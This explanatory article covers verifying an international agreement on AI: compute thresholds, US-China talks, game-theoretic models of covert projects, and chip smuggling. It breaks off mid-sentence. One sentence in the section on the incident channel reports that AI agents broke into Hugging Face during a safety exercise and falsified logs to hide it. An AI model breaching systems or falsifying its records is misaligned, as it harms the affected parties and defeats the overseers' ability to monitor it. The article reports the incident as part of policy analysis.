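# Secret and unregulated AI development outside an international agreement

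## Agreements on AI and the actors they may not reach

An AI pact is an agreement between states, called its parties, that limits AI development or obliges them to declare it and open it to monitoring. An outsider is a state, company or group that the pact does not bind or does not reach. As of December 2026, no international agreement caps the size or abilities of AI models. Several groups have drafted one, and their drafts face a problem familiar from nuclear and chemical arms control. A state that slows down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too, but a rival can promise to stop and continue in secret. A covert project is AI development deliberately hidden from a pact's monitors. Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties are keeping the pact, and enforcement means responding when one of them breaks it.

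### The ingredients of an advanced model

To build a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, a developer needs thousands of chips specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The developer installs them in a data center, a building with enough power and cooling to run them all together. During a training run, which takes weeks or months, the chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its output is good. Researchers design the algorithms, choose the data and fix problems. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

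Compute is the general name for the computing power that all this consumes. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the sum is simple:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

Analysts measure mixed stocks of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed for ninety days would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

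Most proposals regulate compute because the other inputs, algorithms and data, are easy to copy and hard to count. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They argue that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and that monitors could track new ones from a concentrated supply chain.

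An agreement whose rules apply only above a certain amount of compute, called a compute threshold, is vulnerable to gains in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The threshold therefore allows more capable models every year unless it is repeatedly lowered.

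### From a hotline to a halt

The lightest duty a pact can impose is to tell the other side when something has gone wrong. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is an example. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger for a notice: an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This has happened at least once already, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A notification pact lets every party train whatever it likes, even in secret, and a party would break it only by failing to report an incident.

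A declaration pact requires its parties to report large training runs, or the data centers that could host them, but does not forbid any. A data center that its owner has reported to the monitors is called a declared data center. The great powers have no treaty of this kind. The closest thing in force is a regional law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. This duty applies to companies that bring models to the European market, so it does not cover a model that never enters that market. Under such rules, an undeclared run is a violation only because the developer failed to declare it.

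Caps go further and limit how large or capable models may become. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains a detailed version called "Plan A". In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and development continues slowly under shared guardrails, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The parties also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles nuclear deterrence except that each side stands to lose its computing power instead of its cities.

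If every party must publish its AI research, as Plan A proposes, any secret laboratory breaches the agreement, and monitors need not first establish what it was working on. They would still have to find it, and Plan A is not evidence that they could. AI Futures presents the plan as a recommendation, not as its best guess about the future, and in the story the deal succeeds imperfectly and only just in time. AI Futures wrote it as a scenario because it thinks most policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

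A halt is the strictest type of agreement. The one Scher and colleagues propose would stop progress toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first make up its Executive Council. Other states would join to gain security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, be monitored and use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no approval.

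The proposal's upper limit on training compute is below what was used for some models whose weights anyone can already download. By the proposal's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody would be allowed to train a new one on that scale.

Training runs can't be seen from outside, but the machines can, so the proposal also needs a rule about chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars at 2025 prices, together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, after about eighteen days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the outright ban. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily,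 but not the ban, unless its owners ran it for years or linked it with many others.

Better algorithms would undo that. If the threefold yearly gain continued for two years, the same sixteen chips could reach in about 200 days the capability that required 10^24 FLOP at the start. The proposal therefore includes a ban on research that advances general AI or would endanger verification, which is its most contested part. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, better algorithms would still let capability grow. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to learn what those people are doing. This is much softer evidence than a count of chips, which inspectors can repeat, because they have to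 judge whether the people they interview are telling the truth.

In November 2025, the proposers of an international agreement on AI judged that their plan, which has not been tried, would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once. They warned that new AI development methods could undermine it.

### Who might build outside the rules

Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries outside it, and covert state-backed projects in countries inside it. The list should also include private groups that their own government has not noticed, and military or intelligence work that the rules exempt. Some of these four threats involve breaking the law and others do not, which affects what a verifier may do about them.

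A party that runs a covert AI project acts illegally, even if its domestic law permits the project, because it breaches the agreement. Membership also makes cheating easier to detect, since a party has to file declarations, admit inspectors and answer questions, all of which the verifier can check against other evidence. Parties would suspect each other from the start. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but that this may change as governments grasp what is at stake.

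A state that has not joined an agreement on AI cannot violate it, because under the general law of treaties an agreement creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Such a state can develop AI legally and openly, though it may prefer secrecy if it fears sanctions or sabotage. Inspectors have no right to enter it, so members must rely on national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that work without the other side's cooperation. To restrain non-members, the MIRI proposal relies on export controls for chips and chipmaking equipment, then on diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort on measures to disrupt their AI development. It estimates that an American pause without China would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It also estimates that a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would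 likely gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

The legal position of a private firm or group is less clear. A treaty binds states, and a company comes under it only through domestic law. If the government has passed such a law, a company that secretly trains above the threshold breaks it, and the state may be at fault only for poor supervision. If the government has not, the company is unregulated, and the state may have failed in its duty under the agreement. Even the modest incident channel depends on domestic rules. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on what it does not know. Private projects also make it harder to assign blame, since a state caught with a covert project can claim, sometimes truthfully, that a company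 acted alone.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act deliberately excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The exclusion exists because the Union's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers systems that also serve civilian purposes.

The exclusion may do little harm in the Act, which regulates a market. In a pact on advanced AI, it would leave a gap where the motive to race is probably strongest. It would also make violations harder to identify, because a guarded, undeclared data center would be equally consistent with a violation and with lawful defence work, and its owner could tell any inspector it was the latter. The MIRI proposal avoids this ambiguity by basing its thresholds on the size of a training run and not on its purpose, but this means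 asking armed forces to let foreign inspectors near their computers.

### US-China talks in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to nothing close to a cap or a halt on AI development. At official talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser during the talks, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the official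 AI dialogue lapsed for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one.

The first US-China dialogue on AI opened in New York in September as part of the trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. At the Washington summit that followed, the two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Neither measure has any means of verification or enforcement or limits what the two countries develop.

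Some on the Chinese side have outlined a firmer arrangement. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the November round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what should follow if it fails to report them. Agreeing on the consequences of failing to report would be a first step toward enforcement, but it would not reveal a covert project that had no accidents.

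On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. The public evidence for this agreement is mostly Bessent's account. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement issued after the talks mentions it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Bessent's account beside one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi speaks only in general terms of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be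 hard even if both governments acted in good faith, because an officer who weighs a machine's recommendation looks much the same from outside as one who merely clicks "approve".

It is unclear whether the further exchange planned for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that it would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave the date as 27 November. Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the meeting as due that month. By 5 December, no public report had surfaced that the two sides had met or that either had postponed or cancelled the meeting.

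Relations between the US and China had worsened in the meantime. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* describes new Chinese export controls on advanced robots, a US warning to companies about doing business in China, and Chinese complaints about US limits on remote access to computing power abroad. The trade truce expires in January, and the AI dialogue began as part of the same negotiations.

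## Why a state or company might cheat: the gains and the risk of being caught

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to cheat on an AI pact, but the decision is simple enough to write down. A government or company that considers a covert project would gain some amount, G, if the project succeeded unseen. It would lose some amount, L, if monitors caught it in time, and L covers everything from sanctions to sabotage. Call the probability of timely detection p, where "timely" means early enough to stop the violator from gaining the advantage it seeks. If staying within the pact counts as zero, cheating has an expected value of

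(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L).

Suppose a state or company gains 100 if its secret project succeeds and loses 50 if it is caught. The break-even probability of being caught is 100/150, or 0.67, so monitors deter the project if they would catch at least two such projects in three. If the gain triples to 300 and the loss stays at 50, they would have to catch 86 percent. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

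A long project gives monitors more time to find it. If they detect running projects at a steady rate of h per year, their chance of finding one that lasts T years is

p = 1 − exp(−hT)

With h = 0.5, the sums come out as follows:

| Length of project | Chance of timely detection | Value of cheating if G = 100 | Value of cheating if G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39 | +41 | +162 |
| 2 years | 0.63 | +5 | +79 |
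| 3 years | 0.78 | −17 | +28 |
| 4 years | 0.86 | −30 | −3 |

At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, cheating for a prize of 100 stops being worthwhile if the project takes longer than about 2.2 years. For a prize of 300, the limit is about 3.9 years. Short projects with large prizes are therefore the hardest to deter. To deter a one-year project, monitors would have to raise the detection rate to 1.1 a year if the prize is 100, and to almost 2 if it is 300. The parties could raise the penalty, L, instead, but at the original detection rate, deterring a one-year project with a prize of 300 would require an L of about 460, nine times its starting value.

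The formula omits several factors. The detection rate is unlikely to be constant, because a project that uses more chips to finish sooner also leaves more traces. A cheater acts on its own estimate of p, so intelligence capabilities it doesn't know about won't deter it. A project that monitors stop halfway may already have produced something useful. Compliance is also rarely worth exactly zero. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the Plan A team's view that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race. For a country in that position, compliance has a positive value, which cheating would put at risk.

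### Monitors who choose where to look

The probability p also depends on choices the monitors make, which a cheater will try to predict. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the mathematics of such situations. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking, and each side plans for what the other might do. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims first to deter a violation and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

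Suppose an inspection costs the monitors 1, always uncovers a violation if there is one, and in that case prevents harm worth 20. The prize and penalty for the other side are 100 and 50, as before. If the monitors inspected all the time, nobody would cheat and they would be wasting their money, but if they stopped, the other side would gain by cheating. In equilibrium, the monitors inspect 67 percent of the time, which leaves the other side indifferent between cheating and complying, and the other side cheats 5 percent of the time, which leaves the monitors indifferent about paying for an inspection. A heavier penalty would let the monitors inspect less often but would not reduce the rate of cheating.

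The inspector can solve this problem by moving first. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it, applies naturally here. In the example, if monitors commit to inspecting slightly more than two-thirds of the time, a party can expect to lose by cheating, and the 5 percent disappears. This is a reason to write inspection quotas into a pact instead of leaving them to an agency's yearly budget, which governments will want to cut once nobody has caught a cheater for a while.

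### What a hidden model is worth to a company

For a company, the gain from cheating (G) is market leverage, which includes revenue, customers who build products on its models, investors who expect it to stay ahead, and influence over technical standards. The sums are large. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivaled the best American ones, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and interviews on AI risk. The nonprofit estimated in 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

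That tenfold gap does not measure what a technical lead is worth, because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away and have far fewer chips to serve customers with. Giving models away wins users abroad but makes it hard to earn money.

Almost all of this leverage depends on other people knowing about the model. Customers cannot buy a system they have never heard of, and Nvidia's share price moved because DeepSeek released its model publicly. A company that trained an illegal model in secret would have to reveal the model, or at least its abilities, to gain most of the benefit, and the product would then be evidence of the breach. Selling the model also lengthens T in the formula. A one-year training project followed by two years of sales exposes the company for three years, which raises the chance of detection from 0.39 to 0.78. The actual chance would be higher still, because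 a product is easier to notice than a data center.

Some of the value survives secrecy. A company could use the model internally to write software or speed up its research, and sell only the results. It could also finish the model and wait, if it expected the pact to expire or collapse, and then launch well ahead of competitors who had complied. (Smugglers who divert chips need no model at all, since they profit from the resale.)

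Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze the case of the company that waits. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed period, during which the model earns nothing and the rival cannot see it. The firms can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

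Whether pacing holds depends on the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. The paper condenses this into one effective figure for a firm that races. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), no agreement to pace can hold, because the danger is too small to outweigh the profits. Above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold no matter how long models stay hidden. In one of the paper's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

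Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only if the lag between cheating and detection is short enough. A firm that breaks ranks builds a lead until its rival finds out and starts racing too, so a longer lag means a bigger lead. The firm earns nothing from a model while it stays hidden, but it still has a commercial motive to cheat because the reward is only postponed. A verifier can shrink that reward by finding out sooner what companies have built but not released.

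### What a state stands to gain, and how long a lead lasts

A state can benefit from a model without selling it. The most extreme benefit claimed is permanent military dominance. An essay in Lawfare describes the belief that winning the AI race could bring unassailable superiority, and that the country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out. The essay calls the race misguided, but a government that accepts those stakes would value the gain from cheating so highly that no realistic penalty would offset it.

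*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, describes a scenario, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times faster by 2030. A decade of research would then bring a century's worth of advances, and submarines that carry nuclear missiles might no longer be able to hide. The paper also treats computing power as a possible source of national power in its own right, since a country with more of it could put more AI systems to work on its economy and defense.

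The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued in an interview that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. Wide use makes secrecy harder. A government could keep a model that designs a single weapon within a small laboratory, but a model that improves logistics, planning and intelligence across an army has to reach thousands of people, any of whom might talk.

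In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military capability very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. If either condition fails, the first owner gains only an ordinary lead, and ordinary leads in AI have been short. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

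The difference in computing power alone would suggest a gap of about 13 months. Much of the discrepancy comes from distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as quadrupling the Chinese companies' chips would. Rivals couldn't distill a hidden model because they couldn't query it, so a secret lead might last longer than a public one, unless spies obtained the model's weights.

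The gap between countries also matters during a pause because it determines how long the country behind would have to run a covert project to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, starts with a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source dwindles as the gap closes, so if the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

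But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a cheater who starts later has more of them. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, it could do so in 5.7 months. At the detection rate of 0.5 per year used above, the chance of finding the project before it caught up would fall from 39 percent to 30 percent and then to 21 percent. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start.

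Catching up with the leader may gain a cheater little, though. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts after 36 months as planned and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower benefits from its hidden lead only if it can do something decisive with it before then.

The type of pact also affects how much a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a party's chance of winning the race. Under a halt, lawful AI development stops, so any hidden progress puts the cheater ahead. Under Plan A, public research continues slowly, so a covert project has to outpace it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the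 claim that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. If that is right, Plan A lowers G as well as raising p. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* states the expectation that a covert Chinese project would fail, but this assumes that verification is carried out competently and works, which is in dispute.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The value of complying depends on what the other side does, and analysts disagree about how. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and both end up worse off than if they had complied. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the case for racing and disputes it, arguing that racing also endangers the racer and makes opponents more likely to race.

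In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to comply as long as the other does, and cheats only if it expects the other to cheat. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here are the payoffs to one side, as Gan assigns them for the first game and Katzke and Futerman for the second:

| | Both comply | Cheat alone | Both cheat | Comply alone |
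|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stag hunt (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Payoffs can be meaningfully compared only within a row. In the first row, cheating against a rival who complies raises the payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets the open-race payoff of 1.0, which is 1.5 less than it would get by complying. The formula gives 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, even without sanctions. The only threat is that the race will resume, and it is credible because the rival does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting while the other side advances (0.6).

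A 32 percent chance of being caught is only just enough to deter a government that weighs the gains of cheating against the risks. A government that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either party would be willing to pay for in the model. Even 32 percent detection gets more expensive as the follower's catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's example, deterrence costs more than either side gains from the pact after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes a voluntary pact impossible from the start. The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control.

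An agreement is far easier to sustain in the stag hunt. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state does better by complying if it thinks the chance that its rival is complying is more than one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. That conclusion depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than cheating while the rival complies. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

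*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of how competition affects caution, without any agreements. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works equals its safety level. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the winner. At e = 1, a losing team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

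If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety with n teams is μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams is halved, they take every precaution. Under a pact, enmity directly raises G because it makes coming second worse, and a team that did not mind losing would have no reason to cut corners or cheat.

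*Racing to the Precipice* reports a surprising result, that information can make disaster more likely. When each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, and it is also 67 percent when both know everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind has reason to take more risks. This result may not apply to monitoring under an agreement, because the paper's model has no limit to enforce. A verifier has to establish whether each party is within the limit, but does not have to publish how advanced each one is.

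### When suspicion is enough

A state that would rather keep a pact may still cheat because it doubts that the other side will comply. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with a result the United States considers equally bad, either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States therefore builds it, because that seems the smaller risk.

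This can happen even if China has no such project, because the decision depends on Washington's estimate. Evidence that brought the estimate below 10 percent would reverse it. If Beijing reasons the same way, any sign of American preparation raises its own estimate and gives it grounds to start a project. The mutual suspicion of hidden chips that Scher and colleagues expect could trigger this cycle. A verifier therefore has to catch cheaters and also give honest parties convincing proof of each other's honesty.

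In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly that proof has to arrive. In their model, two firms race and either can stop permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is too long, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the paper's example, if a unit of time is a year, racing brings disaster after one year on average. The delay would have to average more than 15 years to support that equilibrium, so delay alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping in this example.

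Distrust is a bigger problem. The paper next considers the case where some rivals would never stop. If a firm thinks it very likely that it faces such a rival, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and somewhat faster news can make matters worse. At one low level of trust, where each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can still stop at the same moment if news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, that arrangement fails because each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The band is narrow and the numbers are illustrative. But the temptation to wait for the other side's proof is familiar from disarmament talks, and it suggests that the parties to a pact should stop together on a fixed date,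 with inspectors already in place.

### Whether frightened leaders would cheat

One counterargument is that leaders worried enough to sign a strict AI pact would not want to build the forbidden system in secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would endanger its own builder. It could provoke rivals into attacking, or it could escape control, and even if neither happened, it would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it. On this view, the only reason to cheat is the belief that someone else is cheating. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Some participants in the debate over Plan A go further and think that if Washington and Beijing were willing to sign such a deal, neither would want to attempt a covert project.

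At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they are sincere, both men have stag-hunt preferences, meaning they would rather pause as long as everyone else does. But while no pact is on offer, they can say this without having to act on it.

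Critics in the Plan A debate answer that fear determines where the parties set the limit, but not whether they keep it. A more powerful model endangers everyone but gives power only to its owner. Suppose a small step beyond the limit is worth 6 to the violator, takes 4 from its rival by shifting the balance of power, and adds risk that each side counts as a loss of 3. Together they lose 4, so a sensible pact would forbid the step, but the violator would still gain 3. If both sides were twice as afraid, each would count the added risk as a loss of 6, and the violator would gain nothing. They would then set the limit lower, where the next step was less dangerous, and violating it would again be tempting.

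*Racing to Ruin* describes the same gap between private and joint incentives. In its example with exponential profits, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The two firms together would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 0.25, but acting separately they continue until it reaches 0.5, even if each can see everything the other does. They do eventually stop, which suggests that fear of the hazard limits how far a violator wants to go. A government that takes the danger seriously is more likely to run a model somewhat over the limit than to try for superintelligence in a bunker. Such a breach is less dangerous, but harder to find because it is smaller and quicker.

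Enough fear of catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country does better by complying if its rival complies too. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if one country advances alone. Raising that to 35 percent, and leaving everything else unchanged, lowers the payoff from cheating alone from 3.2 to 2.45, slightly below the 2.5 from mutual compliance. Even then, a country would need to be about 92 percent sure that its rival would comply before complying was the better choice. If the chance of catastrophe were 40 percent, the same as in an open race, it would still need to be 67 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman's one-in-nine figure comes from assuming that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as cheating alone, and whether leaders see it that way is an empirical question.

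*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which rivals race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. If the prize for coming first is large enough, waiting has no value, and the threat of a shared disaster is a weak reason to hold back if doing so won't prevent it. A pact is supposed to change that last condition. If monitors can show each side that the other has stopped, holding back does prevent the disaster, and the size of the disaster becomes a reason for restraint again.

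Honor or concern for their reputation also sometimes leads governments to keep promises they would gain by breaking, and none of these models includes that. Most of them also leave out disagreement about the danger. The argument from shared fear holds only if everyone who could build the system shares the fear, and China's delegation at the 2024 talks showed little of it.

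## Obtaining AI chips outside the rules

A government or company cheating on an AI agreement would need thousands of chips. It could hold back some of its existing chips, buy more through a front company, rent them in another country, or make them at home and declare only part of the output. The closest evidence on how well these methods work comes from the export controls that the United States has used since 2022 to try to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

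### From the design to the data center

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 percent. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the best chips, this is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

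Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell build the finished chips into servers, usually eight per server. They sell the servers to data center operators, sometimes through several layers of distributors.

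The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow until the chips reach the server factory, so monitors at a few foundries, memory makers and packaging plants could count nearly every one made outside China. Counting gets much harder after the first sale, because a chip lasts for years and its owner can resell it without telling the maker. Grunewald and Fist found that American chip companies often don't know where their products end up and have little legal reason to ask, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. To count old chips, monitors would have to rely on reports from thousands of owners.

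### Export controls as a test case

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Exporters now need a license to send these chips to China, and BIS will not grant one for the newest chips.

China never agreed to the US export controls on chips, so a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip isn't breaking a commitment its government made. American investigators also have very little access in China, where, according to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limit what the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can investigate. Under a pact that included China, monitors would have rights there, and Chinese customs officers would be obliged to help them.

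In other respects a pact might be harder to police. Most known smugglers are traders seeking a profit, while a covert project could have a state's money and intelligence service behind it. It would also need only one or two large deliveries, whereas the smugglers supply a whole market. The record of the controls is therefore good evidence of which routes exist and how long they stay open, but not of how many chips would leak under a pact.

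### How many chips smugglers have moved

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled two smuggling routes rather than adding up confirmed cases. They split each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sells in a year, and took the values from press reports. They then combined the two routes, weighting each by its probability. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

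They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If all the sellers held that much, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings will be fake, and two sellers may be advertising the same stock. But large buyers probably deal directly with suppliers and never appear on such sites. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate is eleven times that, mostly because journalists had since found much bigger deals.

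American prosecutors have since brought more cases, and the one over Supermicro servers is far larger than any that the estimate could draw on:

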